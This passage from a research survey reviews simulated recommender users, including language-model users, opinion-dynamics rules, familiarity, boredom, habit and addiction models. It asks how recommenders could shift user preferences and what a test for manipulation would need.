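RecAgent and Agent4Rec (both 2023) simulate a recommender's users with language models, giving each user a written profile and a memory. In RecInter (2025), simulated users' reviews and purchases change how items appear to other users, and simulated merchants can reply. The simulated user in RecoWorld (2025) revises its "mindset" as it looks through recommendations and, when it is about to leave, can tell the recommender what to change. DyTA4Rec (2025) updates the simulated user's profile as new interactions come in.

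*Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) uses a platform called RecLoop, which represents a user's changing preferences with the two profiles described earlier and two memories. The base profile never changes, while the language model rewrites the current profile every five cycles. Short-term memory holds the user's choices from the last five cycles and the reasons for them. Long-term memory holds the full history, which the model reads before each rewrite.

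In each cycle, the user picks one of five recommended items, and the recommender then retrains on all users' choices. The user has to pick something, so it can't lose interest or leave. The base profile also keeps the user near its starting point during each rewrite, and a run of 15 cycles allows at most three rewrites. These design choices limit how far any recommender could shift a user's preferences.

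The study included about 4,900 users for office products and 19,400 for toys and games. It compared two conventional recommenders, which score items individually, with two generative ones, which represent each item as a short sequence of codes and produce the codes one at a time. Recommendations became more concentrated on popular items with all four recommenders. The variety of categories shown to each user also fell in most cases, though generally more slowly with the generative recommenders.

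The generative systems had a less consistent advantage in keeping users' recommendations different from one another. On office products, the average overlap between two users' lists ended at 0.223 and 0.138 for the conventional systems and at 0.108 and 0.064 for the generative ones. On toys and games, one generative system, TIGER, had the lowest overlap at 0.014, but the other, OneRec, had the highest at 0.057.

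The generative systems also concentrated their recommendations in fewer regions of the catalogue over time, which was only partly visible in the recommendation lists. The first code in an item's sequence roughly selects a broad region of the catalogue. On office products, TIGER's ten most common first codes accounted for 27% of its recommendations at the start and 87% at the end. On toys and games, larger versions of OneRec kept more codes in use. The study ran each configuration only once and did not calibrate its simulated users against real behaviour, so small differences between systems deserve little weight.

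These measurements describe what the recommender showed, not what users preferred. A recommender that retrains on data from its own users can narrow its lists even if their preferences stay the same. The recommenders were also trained only to predict the next choice, with no reward for planning ahead. RecLoop therefore produced information cocoons but did not test whether a recommender would learn to change users' preferences.

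### What a manipulation test would need

The table compares the environments described in most detail above. The last column covers only the experiments published with each one.

| Environment | What changes in the user | What changes it | Can the researcher read the true preference? | Manipulation test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RecSim, Choc and Kale | Satisfaction | Kaleness of consumed items | Yes, but tastes are fixed | No, measured engagement |
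| RecSim, shifting interests | Interest in topics | Topics of recommended items | Yes, and so can the recommender | No, measured engagement |
| RecSim NG, interest model | Position in topic space | Content and quality of consumed items | Yes | No, measured engagement |
| SARDINE | Tastes and boredom | Clicked items and repetition | Yes | No, measured clicks and boredom |
| RecLoop | Written profile and memory | Chosen items and reflection | Only as text | No, measured variety of items shown |

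The platforms built from equations mostly need only small additions. On SARDINE, a researcher could train one recommender with the influence weight at 0.95 and another with it at 1. Setting the weight to 1 freezes users' tastes but leaves boredom in place. Running both recommenders on initially identical users who respond to influence, and recording the users' true tastes at every step, would show whether the first had learned to exploit changes in taste. Kasirzadeh and Evans proposed this comparison. Repeating it with a myopic learner and with several longer horizons would show whether planning ahead was responsible.

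A score for the user that doesn't depend on engagement is harder to add. SARDINE counts only clicks, so it would need one of the standards discussed earlier, such as valuing every item by the user's starting tastes. Choc and Kale comes closest to having such a score, because satisfaction and engagement can move in opposite directions.

A user simulated by a language model has no list of tastes to record. Its current profile is readable, but its choices also depend on its memory and on the language model itself, so either the profile or the choices may change without the other. A more direct method would be to copy the user before and after a run and offer both copies the same fixed set of test items, keeping the answers out of the original's memory. Testing a third copy after a run with a random recommender would show how much the user drifts anyway. This test can't show whether the simulated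 user's preferences change as a person's would.

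## How do opinion-dynamics models make exposure change what a user wants?

Opinion dynamics is the study of how people's views change as they encounter new information or other people's views. Its models usually consist of a short rule for a single step, which researchers repeat many times. Such a rule can also determine how a simulated user's preferences change, but the results depend heavily on which rule is chosen. Random content makes people more moderate under one common rule, while under another, showing everyone the same random content splits them into two opposed camps.

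### Averaging with a fixed prejudice

SARDINE's users mix their old tastes with the items they click. Rossi, Polderman and Frasca (2019), in *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations*, add a pull back towards where the user started. They model a person who reads news about one issue. Her opinion o lies between −1 (firmly against) and +1 (firmly for), and each article has a position p of either −1 or +1. After each headline, her opinion becomes

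αo₀ + βo + γp,

where o₀ is her starting opinion, or "prejudice", and the three weights add up to 1. She clicks with probability ½ + ½op, so a reader at 0.3 clicks on 65% of the articles in favour and 35% of those against.

Rossi and colleagues deliberately made the headline shift the user's opinion whether or not she clicks. Her confirmation bias affects only her clicks, so any bias in her final opinion must come through the recommender.

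In one of their simulations, α is 0.15, β is 0.70, γ is 0.15 and the reader's opinion starts at 0.3. One article in favour moves it to 0.15 × 0.3 + 0.70 × 0.3 + 0.15 = 0.405. Two more move it to 0.479 and then 0.530. If she saw only such articles, her opinion would settle at 0.65 rather than 1, because her prejudice of 0.3 is part of every update.

The recommender keeps count of which position has the higher click rate so far. It shows that position with probability 1 − ε and the other with probability ε. The average position it shows is therefore 1 − 2ε when "for" is ahead and −(1 − 2ε) when "against" is ahead. Her opinion stops moving, on average, when the rule returns the same value that went in, which happens at

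(αo₀ ± γ(1 − 2ε)) / (α + γ).

With ε at 0.05, the reader settles at 0.6 if "for" stays ahead and at −0.3 if "against" does. Early clicks, which are partly luck, can therefore decide which side she ends up on. The gap between the two resting points is 2γ/(α + γ) × (1 − 2ε), which does not depend on her prejudice.

| Weight on prejudice (α) | Weight on articles (γ) | Randomness (ε) | Long-run gap |
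|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0 |

A strong enough prejudice rules out one of the two outcomes. With the weights in the second row, readers who start beyond 0.45 in either direction should always end up on the side they already leaned towards.

When "for" stays ahead, the reader at 0.3 eventually clicks on 77% of what she sees, compared with 50% for a random feed. If her opinion had stayed at 0.3, she would have clicked on 63.5% of the same recommendations, so half of the recommender's gain comes from moving her opinion. When "against" stays ahead, the recommender also gets clicks on 63.5%, no more than it would from a reader whose opinion never changed. The recommender only counts clicks. It doesn't plan or model its influence, which comes from the feedback loop between its recommendations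 and her clicks.

More randomness weakens the effect but also lowers the click rate. Raising ε to 0.25 cuts the gap from 0.9 to 0.5 and the click rate on the "for" side from 77% to 60%. With a completely random feed, the reader settles at 0.15, which is more moderate than where she began.

The human evidence for averaging comes mainly from experiments on discussion. Rossi and colleagues cite face-to-face and online studies in which people's opinions were closer together after a discussion than before. They also cite work showing that people often change their minds based on very little information, which is why they include headlines in the average. These findings support the direction of the rule but provide little evidence about the weights, and reading a headline is different from discussing a topic with someone. Rossi and colleagues also mention studies of Facebook in which people's social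 connections filtered political content more than the ranking algorithm did.

Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025), in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, analyse a similar effect with a more capable learner. Their recommender is a contextual bandit, an algorithm that predicts ratings from the known attributes of users and items and updates after each response. It assumes that tastes are fixed, but the users in the model drift towards whatever it recommends. Lankireddy and colleagues replace the random process with differential equations that describe its average motion, and study the long-run behaviour of these equations.

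Under certain conditions, the recommender still learns the population's preferences despite its wrong assumption. But the more it exploits what it has learned instead of exploring, the more it can polarise its users. So accurate predictions are weak evidence that a recommender hasn't changed what its users want.

### Biased assimilation

An averaging user moves towards everything she sees. Under biased assimilation, a user moves towards content she already agrees with and away from content she disagrees with. In the version by Hązła, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *A Geometric Model of Opinion Polarization*, an opinion u is a list of numbers, one per topic, scaled so that their squares add up to 1. It can be pictured as an arrow of length 1. An item v is another such arrow. The agreement between them, calculated like an item's value in the earlier choice model, is 1 if the arrows point the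 same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. After seeing the item, the user's opinion becomes

u + η × (agreement) × v,

shrunk back to length 1. The constant η sets how strongly items affect people.

With η = 1, a user at (0.5, 0.87) sees an item at (1, 0), and their agreement with it is 0.5. The rule adds 0.5 × (1, 0) to the user's position, giving (1, 0.87), which is rescaled to (0.76, 0.65). A second user, at (−0.5, 0.87), dislikes the item and moves to (−0.76, 0.65).

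| Times shown | Agreement, first user | Agreement, second user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 0.76 | −0.76 |
| 2 | 0.92 | −0.92 |
| 3 | 0.98 | −0.98 |

Each showing doubles the component of a user's opinion along the item's direction and leaves the rest unchanged, so the first user's opinion ends up matching the item and the second user's ends up exactly opposite to it. Under mere exposure, where familiarity alone makes users like an item, the second user would have come to like it too.

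*Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (Dean and Morgenstern, 2022) applies this rule to a recommender's users and uses agreement as the reward. A user whose tastes never changed would give the item in the example 0.5 every time. The first user in the table soon gives it almost 1, and the recommender's total shortfall from a perfect score over unlimited showings is only about 0.86. Repeatedly showing her any item she likes even slightly will eventually bring her rating of it close to 1. Dean and Morgenstern therefore call maximising ratings an almost trivial goal here. The reward barely distinguishes one liked item from another, although the recommender's choice determines what she ends up liking. When there are fewer items than users, people's tastes also converge on the available items and lose their variety.

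A recommender can also steer a user to something she currently dislikes if it first shows her something in between. Suppose the target is 120 degrees from her opinion, so that showing it directly would repel her. Showing her an item halfway between the two twice brings her to about 83 degrees from the target, where she agrees with it slightly. Showing her the target itself five times then brings her within about 15 degrees of it. Hązła and colleagues suggest that much real persuasion works this way, with the speaker arguing that something is good because it resembles something the listener already likes.

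A recommender can control a user's tastes more finely by mixing items than by showing only one. Dean and Morgenstern show that a random mix can draw her taste to a point between the items, provided they are close enough to that point. If the items are 30 degrees either side of her current taste, showing each half the time keeps her taste roughly where it is, while showing only one would move it to that item. If they are 60 degrees either side, the same mix pushes her taste towards a perpendicular direction. Dean and Morgenstern use this result to design a recommender that leaves people's tastes nearly unchanged. The guarantee assumes that people become less impressionable over time, and the recommender has to know or infer their initial tastes.

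#### Why random content polarises people

Hązła and colleagues prove that if everyone sees the same sequence of uniformly random items, any two people's opinions end up either identical or exactly opposite. To see why, suppose two people's opinions are 80 degrees apart. An item midway between them appeals to both people and brings their opinions to about 46 degrees apart. An item 30 degrees from the first person's opinion, on the side away from the second's, appeals to the first person and repels the second, leaving their opinions 110 degrees apart.

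Averaged over all possible items, these changes cancel out, so the expected angle after the next item equals the current angle. Because the angle also has to stay between 0 and 180 degrees, it must eventually settle. It can only settle at 0 or 180, because at any angle in between there is always a real chance that the next item will move it noticeably. Since the expected angle never changes, two people who start 60 degrees apart become opposites with probability 60/180, or one third.

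Opinions form camps only if everyone sees the same random items. If each person received their own random sequence, their opinions would change independently. A researcher who uses a random recommender as the baseline for natural change, as Carroll and colleagues did, should therefore check whether all users see the same items.

Polarisation can also link unrelated topics. Hązła and colleagues simulate an advertiser who ties a new product that nobody has an opinion about to an existing political topic. Seeing the advert once moves a person's opinion from 0.60 to 0.71 on the political topic and from 0 to 0.25 on the product. Someone who starts at −0.60 on the political topic moves to −0.71, and from 0 to −0.25 on the product. Although the advertiser only wanted sales, both people are now more extreme, and their politics predict what they think of the product.

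*Polarization in Geometric Opinion Dynamics* (Gaitonde, Kleinberg and Tardos, 2021) extends the result to several variants, including one in which people also influence each other. The exception is when all the items are perpendicular to each other. With two such items shown equally often, each showing doubles everyone's lean towards that item or its opposite. People spend most of their time bunched near one item or its opposite, but the balance between the two items keeps shifting back, and people's differences reappear each time. *Geometric opinion exchange polarizes in every dimension* (Alidou, Baligács and Hązła, 2025) proves that people also end up in two opposite groups when they only exchange opinions with each other, for any number of topics.

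These proofs all assume that disagreement repels people, but the human evidence for this is mixed. The classic support is a 1979 study by Lord and colleagues. *Biased Assimilation, Homophily and the Dynamics of Polarization* (2012) reproduces its findings with a different equation that has an adjustable bias. In a fixed environment, a person with a bias above 1 moves to one extreme or the other, while a person with a bias below 1 moves to a point in between. Predicting whether people will polarise therefore requires measuring their bias.

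Hązła and colleagues also cite an experiment in which social media users who followed accounts with opposing views kept their views and often became more extreme. But they acknowledge other research in which exposure to conflicting views reduced polarisation. Their rule is unusually strong, since an item and its exact opposite change any given user's opinions in the same way. Most of this evidence concerns political opinions, so applying the rule to taste in music or films is a further assumption.

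### Chosen preferences

In the two previous families, content acts on the user directly. Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues (2021), in *A Theory of Chosen Preferences*, instead have people adopt the outlook that they expect to serve them best. An outlook, or "worldview", determines how much a person enjoys each option. Suppose a viewer could love either documentaries or comedy clips:

| | Enjoyment of documentaries | Enjoyment of comedy clips |
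|---|---|---|
| As a documentary lover | 6 | 0 |
| As a comedy lover | 0 | 10 |

She scores each possible taste by what she would watch if she had it:

(1 − λ) × (enjoyment according to the new taste) + λ × (enjoyment according to her current taste).

The number λ, between 0 and 1, measures how inflexible the user is. If she is a pure documentary lover, staying one scores 6 and becoming a comedy lover scores 10(1 − λ). Switching therefore scores 7 when λ is 0.3, so she switches, but only 5 when λ is 0.5, so she stays.

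Mixed tastes are less stable. Suppose λ is 0.5 and her taste is 80% documentary and 20% comedy, so she currently values documentaries at 4.8 and comedy at 2. Becoming a pure documentary lover scores 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 4.8 = 5.4, while becoming a pure comedy lover scores 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6, so she gives up documentaries even though she prefers them today. She would become a pure documentary lover only if her taste started above 87.5% documentary.

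Bernheim and colleagues prove in an appendix that, in this kind of case, people move to a pure outlook in one step and stay there. When one outlook is more enjoyable whatever the person does, someone strongly attached to the other may take several steps to reach the more enjoyable one.

They also prove that removing an option for long enough can change someone's outlook permanently. The pure documentary lover with λ at 0.5 would normally keep her taste. If each round counts for 10% less than the one before, keeping it is worth 54 in total and switching to comedy is worth 45. But if documentaries disappear for three rounds, waiting for them to return is worth at most about 41, so she switches at once and no longer wants documentaries when they come back. A tax or subsidy that makes her choose comedy for long enough has the same effect.

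A recommender could do something similar by hiding documentaries for a while. If its reward is her enjoyment, it then earns 10 per round instead of 6. It only needs to control what she expects to find, so it can do this without a persuasive item. She makes the change herself, for reasons that make sense to her, but her original taste gives the comedy clips a value of 0. As with Bob, we can't tell from the numbers alone whether she has been well served.

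Carroll and colleagues adapted this theory for the simulated users in their 2022 work on preference shifts. These users form expectations about future recommendations from what the recommender has shown them, then move towards tastes that the expected content would satisfy, weighing those against their current tastes. How consistently users choose also depends on their tastes. The choice model's parameter β is 1 at one point in the range of tastes and rises to 4 at another, where users pick the better item far more reliably. A recommender can therefore make users more profitable by moving them to the second point, even if the items it offers don't improve.

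This family has the least direct evidence from people of the three. Bernheim and colleagues offer their theory as a potential explanation for a variety of observed behaviour, which is much weaker evidence than measuring how people revise their tastes when a feed changes. Carroll and colleagues say they can't guarantee that their results would carry over to real users, and they expect real preferences to depend on many other beliefs, including beliefs about the world.

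### Controlling the loop

*Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) treats the recommender as a controller that has to keep people's opinions within reasonable limits while still engaging them. The recommender does this by occasionally showing users something that differs from their current opinion. The paper simulates 100 people for 30 steps at different levels of diversity. More diversity weakens the feedback between recommendations and opinions, but the designer has to balance this against engagement, as in Rossi and colleagues' model.

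Mariano and Frasca (2026), in *Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, extend that averaging model to many connected users and several topics. Their recommender minimises a running cost. For one user and one topic, leaving out a term that keeps neighbours' recommendations similar, the cost is

−e·x·u + a·x² + d·(x − x₀)² + c·u²,

where x is the user's opinion, u is the recommendation and x₀ is where the opinion would settle without the recommender. The weight e rewards recommendations that match the user's opinion. The other weights penalise extreme opinions (a), departures from x₀ (d) and forceful recommendations (c).

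The system is well behaved if a + d is greater than e²/(4c). For any opinion x, the recommendation with the lowest immediate cost is u = ex/(2c). Substituting this into the cost formula leaves a term (a + d − e²/(4c))x². If the coefficient of x² is negative, the cost keeps falling as x becomes more extreme, so the recommender gains by making opinions more extreme. With a and d at 0.5 and c at 1, the coefficient is 0.75 when e is 1 and −1.25 when e is 3. A company that doubles the weight on engagement needs four times the penalty on extreme or displaced opinions to keep the same proportional margin.

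Mariano and Frasca prove that with badly chosen weights, opinions can grow without bound, disagreement can increase, or there may be no best recommendation. The unbounded growth is possible only because the model doesn't cap opinions, but the incentive to make them more extreme doesn't depend on the lack of a cap.

A follow-up paper, *Structured Positive-Definite Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (Mariano and Frasca, 2026), shows that with well-chosen weights the problem splits into two parts. The designer first computes the best resting point for everyone's opinions, then a fixed rule for steering people there. This makes the recommender's influence explicit but not neutral, because the penalty on extreme opinions treats 0 as ideal and so favours moving someone with a firm and well-founded view towards having no view. The controller also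 has to observe people's opinions and know how they change. If real users follow biased assimilation instead of averaging, the opposing content meant to moderate them could make their opinions more extreme.

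## How are familiarity, boredom, habit and addiction simulated?

The evidence behind opinion-dynamics rules mostly concerns political views. To model people choosing songs or videos, *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (Curmei, Haupt and colleagues, 2022) turns three well-known effects from psychology experiments into update rules. In each rule, the user's tastes π and an item v are lists of numbers. The user's rating is the agreement between the two lists, calculated as in the earlier choice model, plus noise.

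### Familiarity, surprise and adaptation

Mere exposure is the tendency to like things more after encountering them repeatedly. After each recommendation, the user's tastes become

π + γ(v − π),

so they move a fraction γ of the way towards the item, whatever rating the user gave it. This is much like RecSim NG's rule for shifting interests, but without the item's quality, so even a bad item draws the user closer.

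As evidence, Curmei and colleagues cite *The mere exposure effect for consumer products* (Hekkert, Thurgood and Whitfield, 2013), in which people saw pictures of plausible but invented products, which they could not have seen before. Each extra exposure raised a product's attractiveness by about 0.2 points on a 7-point scale, but by only 0.03 points when the context drew attention to the product's appearance. A single value of γ for everything on a screen is therefore hard to defend, since a picture in the background may have several times the effect of one that the user examines.

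Under Curmei and colleagues' rule, an indifferent user's liking can only rise towards a ceiling. This shape is also doubtful. Montoya, Horton and colleagues (2017), in *A re-examination of the mere exposure effect*, combined 268 curves from 81 articles and found an inverted U, in which liking rises with repetition and then falls, for visual material but not for sounds.

In simulations with up to 5,000 items, a recommender that always picked the item with the highest predicted rating ended up repeating one item, and the user's tastes settled on it. Random recommendations left users with no strong tastes. A recommender that favoured high-rated items but varied its choices made users' tastes wander.

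Curmei and colleagues also built a recommender that exploits this wandering. It shows only items that lie in the direction in which the user's estimated tastes have just moved, which keeps those tastes circling through the catalogue. The user sees many kinds of items and rates them highly, because her tastes keep following the recommendations. They compared this method with an ordinary recommender that is provably the best at trading off ratings against variety. The new method did worse for users with fixed tastes but better on both measures for users who responded to exposure. The recommender designed to keep changing what people want would therefore score higher on a test that measured only engagement and variety.

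The second effect, operant conditioning, is the tendency to repeat behaviour that had good results and avoid behaviour that had bad ones. In this rule, the user's reaction depends on a surprise s, the arctangent of her current rating minus her average past rating, with recent ratings counting most. A pleasant surprise moves her tastes a fraction γ|s| of the way towards the item, and a disappointment moves them the same fraction of the way towards its exact opposite, −v. (The paper's printed formula for s has the subtraction the wrong way round, which would make disappointing items more popular.)

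When a user already likes an item, a disappointment changes her rating much more than an equal pleasant surprise. If her rating is 0.9 and γ is 0.1, a pleasant surprise of size 0.4 raises the rating to 0.904, while a disappointment of that size lowers it to 0.824. In the simulations, this produced cycles of enthusiasm and boredom. The recommender repeated a well-liked item until the user's expectations rose to match her enjoyment. A slightly worse experience then counted as a disappointment, her rating fell further below her expectations, and she lost interest in almost everything until her expectations had fallen too.

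Curmei and colleagues know of no psychological evidence for such cycles and suggest that the cycles may reveal a flaw in the rule. The evidence for applying conditioning to tastes is also indirect. In the shopping experiment they cite, many people followed incentives such as cheaper delivery, but people can change what they choose without changing what they like.

Hedonic adaptation is the return of happiness to a baseline after a change. The rule is

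π + γ(π̄ − π),

where π̄ is the user's baseline taste. What the recommender shows makes no difference, so on its own this rule gives it nothing to exploit. Combined with mere exposure, it makes influence costly to maintain. If γ is 0.1 for exposure and 0.01 for adaptation, showing one item constantly holds the user's tastes 91% of the way from her baseline to that item. If the recommendations stop, half of that shift disappears in about 69 steps.

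The experiments that Curmei and colleagues cite for this effect all measured enjoyment on a 100-point scale:

| What people experienced | Fall in enjoyment |
|---|---|
| A sticker on an everyday object, over three days | 4.5 points |
| An image from a web search, shown six times for 10 seconds | 1.75 to 7.75 points |
| A song, between 10 seconds and one minute in | 15 points |
| A painting, shown three times for 15 seconds | about 12 points |

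These effects are substantial, but they fit the equation poorly. They show people tiring of one particular thing, whereas the equation describes a general return to old tastes that would happen whatever people saw. They are better evidence for models of boredom.

### Boredom

SARDINE's users stop clicking after too much of one topic. Liu, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues (2020), in *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects*, describe a more gradual process, in which each item has its own satiation level s. At every step, the level becomes

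γ × (s + 1) if the recommender has just shown the item, and γ × s if it hasn't.

The item's reward is b − λs, where b is its appeal when fresh and λ is the strength of boredom. The table uses values from one of the paper's illustrations (b = 3, γ = 0.5, λ = 3) but leaves out the random noise. The recommender shows the item four times and then stops showing it.

| Step | Shown? | Satiation | Reward if shown |
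|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 0 | 3.00 |
| 2 | Yes | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| 3 | Yes | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 4 | Yes | 0.88 | 0.38 |
| 5 | No | 0.94 | 0.19 |
| 6 | No | 0.47 | 1.59 |
| 7 | No | 0.23 | 2.30 |
| 8 | No | 0.12 | 2.65 |

The four showings yield about 5.6 in total, while alternating between two such items yields 10.5 over the same four steps. In the long run, showing one item constantly yields nothing, rotating two yields 2 per step, and rotating three yields about 2.6 per step.

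Liu and colleagues prove that if all items have the same values and there is no noise, the best policy is to cycle through them. A myopic recommender follows this policy without planning, because the item shown least recently is always the most appealing. Planning helps when items differ. Suppose a favourite is worth 2.75 when fresh and an alternative is worth 2, with γ at 0.5 and λ at 1 for both. Over three steps, a myopic recommender can show the favourite every time and earn a total of 7. Showing the alternative in the middle earns 7.25, because the favourite regains some of its appeal.

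These users always recover completely and b never changes, so the recommender can temporarily reduce an item's appeal but can't give anyone a new taste. Satiation also applies to each item separately, so a diner who is tired of one pizzeria still likes the one next door. Liu and colleagues suggest linking similar items as a next step.

### Impulse and judgement

None of the users so far can regret a click. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, give each user two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and responds only to the current item. System 2 thinks ahead, and its judgement defines the user's welfare. The model has four numbers:

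- v̄ is the average value of an item to system 2.
- W is the value of spending that time elsewhere.
- q is the probability, after each item, that system 2 still has an interest in more.
- p is the "moreishness" of the content, the probability that an item makes system 1 carry on automatically.

A session has two phases. At first system 2 wants to be there, which lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v̄ − W per item. Once system 2 has had enough, the user still can't leave until an item fails to hook system 1. This second phase lasts p/(1 − p) items on average and costs W per item. On average, then:

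- session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)
- welfare = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The table sets v̄ to 1.5, W to 1 and q to 0.9, and changes only the moreishness.

| Moreishness (p) | Items per session | Welfare per session |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.50 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 13 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

As moreishness rises, sessions get longer and the user gets less out of them. At a moreishness of 0.9, a visit would last 19 items and leave her welfare 4 lower than if she hadn't visited, so system 2 never opens the app. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness changes, engagement peaks exactly where welfare reaches zero. A company tracking session length would therefore see it rise steadily until the user suddenly quit.

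The company in this model wants its users to be happy, but it can see only how long they stay. If it improved the content by raising v̄ and q instead, sessions would also get longer, so it could not tell from session data alone which change it had made. More tempting content can also be better for users. If v̄ in the example rises by 0.4 for each unit of moreishness, welfare is highest at a moreishness of 0.5, with sessions of 11 items. Engagement keeps rising until sessions reach almost 19 items, when welfare is again zero.

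The user's foresight protects her here. Someone who underestimated her own impulses would keep coming back at a moreishness of 0.9 and be worse off each time, so a recommender rewarded for engagement would have no reason to stop there. *Recommendation and Temptation* (2024) describes another harm, which a log of clicks would not record. Tempting content can hurt even people who resist it, by creating a desire that is unpleasant to leave unmet.

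Two-system users are useful for a manipulation test mainly because they provide a measure of welfare separate from engagement. The measure depends on choosing to treat system 2's preferences as the person's real ones, which is the same kind of choice as the privileged reward described earlier. Kleinberg and colleagues' users also don't change, because p, q and v̄ stay the same however much they watch. The paper distinguishes moreishness from addiction for this reason.

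### Habit

Two related studies make the user a reinforcement learner. Bolis, Livella and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Benefits and Risks*, simulate a person who values each action in two ways. A habitual part remembers how rewarding the action has been, and a goal-directed part works out its consequences from a mental map of the world. The value that determines the choice is

β × goal-directed value + (1 − β) × habitual value.

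Suppose scrolling has a habitual value of 1 but a goal-directed value of −0.5, because it leads to a bad evening. Going for a run has a habitual value of 0.2 and a goal-directed value of 0.6. With β at 0.5, the run scores 0.40 and scrolling 0.25, so the user runs. With β at 0.3, scrolling scores 0.55 and the run 0.32, so the user scrolls, although their mental map is no worse.

The user moves between states that include "healthy", "neutral", app use and the after-effects of overuse. The recommender is a bandit that learns which of four kinds of content the user accepts most often. Bolis and colleagues ran 900 simulations for each combination of settings. The recommender reliably found the content that drew users in. Users with a higher β were less likely to become addicted. When the researchers hid the healthy state from users by setting the probability of reaching it to zero, many more users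 became addicted, even with β at 0.5.

These counts warrant some caution, because Bolis and colleagues count any user who isn't following the best possible policy as "addicted". That includes users who haven't learned the policy yet, and habitual learners tend to learn slowly.

In *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives*, Livella, Bolis and colleagues (2026) use a better definition of addiction. They divide each run into blocks of 200 steps and call a user addicted in a block if she chooses short-term rewards too often. Otherwise, she counts as healthy, balanced (mixing app use with healthy activities) or uncertain. A short session has a 50% chance of turning into a long one, and long sessions can have after-effects. They ran 200 simulations of 100,000 steps for each type of user.

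With a recommender built only for engagement, most users who found most of the content addictive became addicted, while those who found little of it addictive gradually left the platform. Few users settled into balanced use. Livella and colleagues then added a second module, which was rewarded when users avoided content and penalised for prolonged use. This reduced addiction, but many users left the platform. Letting both modules learn from every interaction made balanced use more stable, and the result held with 16 kinds of content instead of four.

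Neither recommender plans ahead. The engagement module gets +1 when a user accepts a recommendation and −1 when she rejects it, and it learns to repeat what she accepts. The user's habit grows because that content keeps rewarding her. As in Rossi and colleagues' model of news readers, a feedback loop can cause harm without any long-term strategy. But Livella and colleagues decided in advance which states were healthy and how likely overuse was, so their simulations can't show how common such harm is.

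### Addiction

Economists usually model addiction with a stock of past consumption, following *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (Becker and Murphy, 1988). At each step, part of the stock fades and new consumption adds to it. A larger stock makes further consumption more attractive (reinforcement) but can also leave the person worse off at any given level of consumption (tolerance).

A small example shows how reinforcement affects a recommender. Suppose an ordinary video always holds a viewer for 1 minute, while an episode of a series holds her for 0.5 minutes plus 0.2 for each unit of stock. Each episode adds 1 to the stock, and a fifth of the stock fades at every step. She watches the first episode for 0.5 minutes, the second for 0.7 and the fifth for 1.09, eventually reaching 1.5 minutes per episode. By the ninth step, the series has held her for longer in total than ordinary videos would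 have. A myopic recommender would never start the series, because the first episode holds her for less time than an ordinary video. The steering item in the first example changed the user permanently, but a craving fades without new episodes. After four steps without one, even a viewer who had reached 1.5 minutes per episode would watch the next for only 0.91.

Xu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory*, fitted a model of this kind to records from two short-video datasets. One has about a million interactions from 10,000 volunteers, and the other covers 1,411 users of Kuaishou. Their equation is

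preference = aC − ½bC² + wCT,

where C is the logarithm of the time spent on the current video and T is the stock from earlier videos in the session. "Preference" is the predicted chance of a click plus the share of the video watched. A positive w means that earlier watching makes current watching more rewarding, which Xu and colleagues treat as the sign of addiction.

On average, w was positive in both datasets. Xu and colleagues take the ratio a/b as the length of the addictive phase, after which fatigue sets in. They report a length of 6.7 minutes for the first dataset and 4.9 minutes for the second. Data from an online shop showed almost no such pattern. Among the volunteers, w was close to zero for people who had watched fewer than 100 videos and highest for those who had watched 100 to 200. The heaviest users had a moderate w but a longer addictive phase.

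There are several reasons to doubt that these numbers measure addiction:

- Watch time appears on both sides of the equation, since the share of a video watched is part of "preference". Some of the fit is therefore automatic.
- The stock barely accumulates. Xu and colleagues set its fading rate to 0.9 per video, so a single video accounts for most of it.
- People in the mood for videos will watch several in a row for longer, even if none of them affects the next. Separating these explanations is a general problem with fitting such rules to logs.
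- The outside check is weak. Xu and colleagues compare their 6.7 and 4.9 minutes with an average of 5.63 minutes from an earlier study, but that study was about students watching video lectures.

They also report that young people are more prone to addiction, based on figures of 35.9% for young users, 34.1% for middle-aged users and 30.0% for older users. These figures add up to 100%, so they seem to be each age group's share of the addicted users. We can't tell which age group is at greater risk without knowing how many users of each age were in the data.

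Xu and colleagues then trained a language model to play the users, rewarding it according to the fitted equation, first for an average user and then for each individual. Without this training, the language model never showed the fatigue phase. Training reduced its average error in predicting a session's watch time on the volunteer data from 6.84 to 2.03, compared with 2.28 for the best alternative training method. After training, the error for single videos was still 0.63. The model predicts watch time on a logarithmic scale, and if the errors use that scale too, a typical prediction for a single video was off by a factor of about four.

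Finally, Xu and colleagues reordered the videos in each session to increase variety and promote less popular ones. The simulated users' addictive phase fell from 6.7 minutes to about 2.3, and w became negative. This is a testable prediction about real people but not yet good evidence about them, because the researchers used the same addiction equation to train the simulated users and to measure the improvement. They also point out that a company could instead use the simulator to schedule videos so that adult users keep watching without burning out.

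### What each kind of user rewards

These rules give a recommender different reasons to act, and a myopic learner can discover only some of them.

| User | What earns the most engagement | Can a myopic recommender find it? |
|---|---|---|
| Gets bored | Variety, with rests for favourites | Yes, if items are alike |
| Likes what is familiar | Repeating items until tastes match them | Often, by repeating an early favourite |
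| Forms habits | Repeating whatever the user accepts | Yes |
| Has an impulsive side | More tempting items, until the user quits | Yes, by trial and error |
| Builds up a craving | An early sacrifice, then upkeep | Not if the first step costs engagement |

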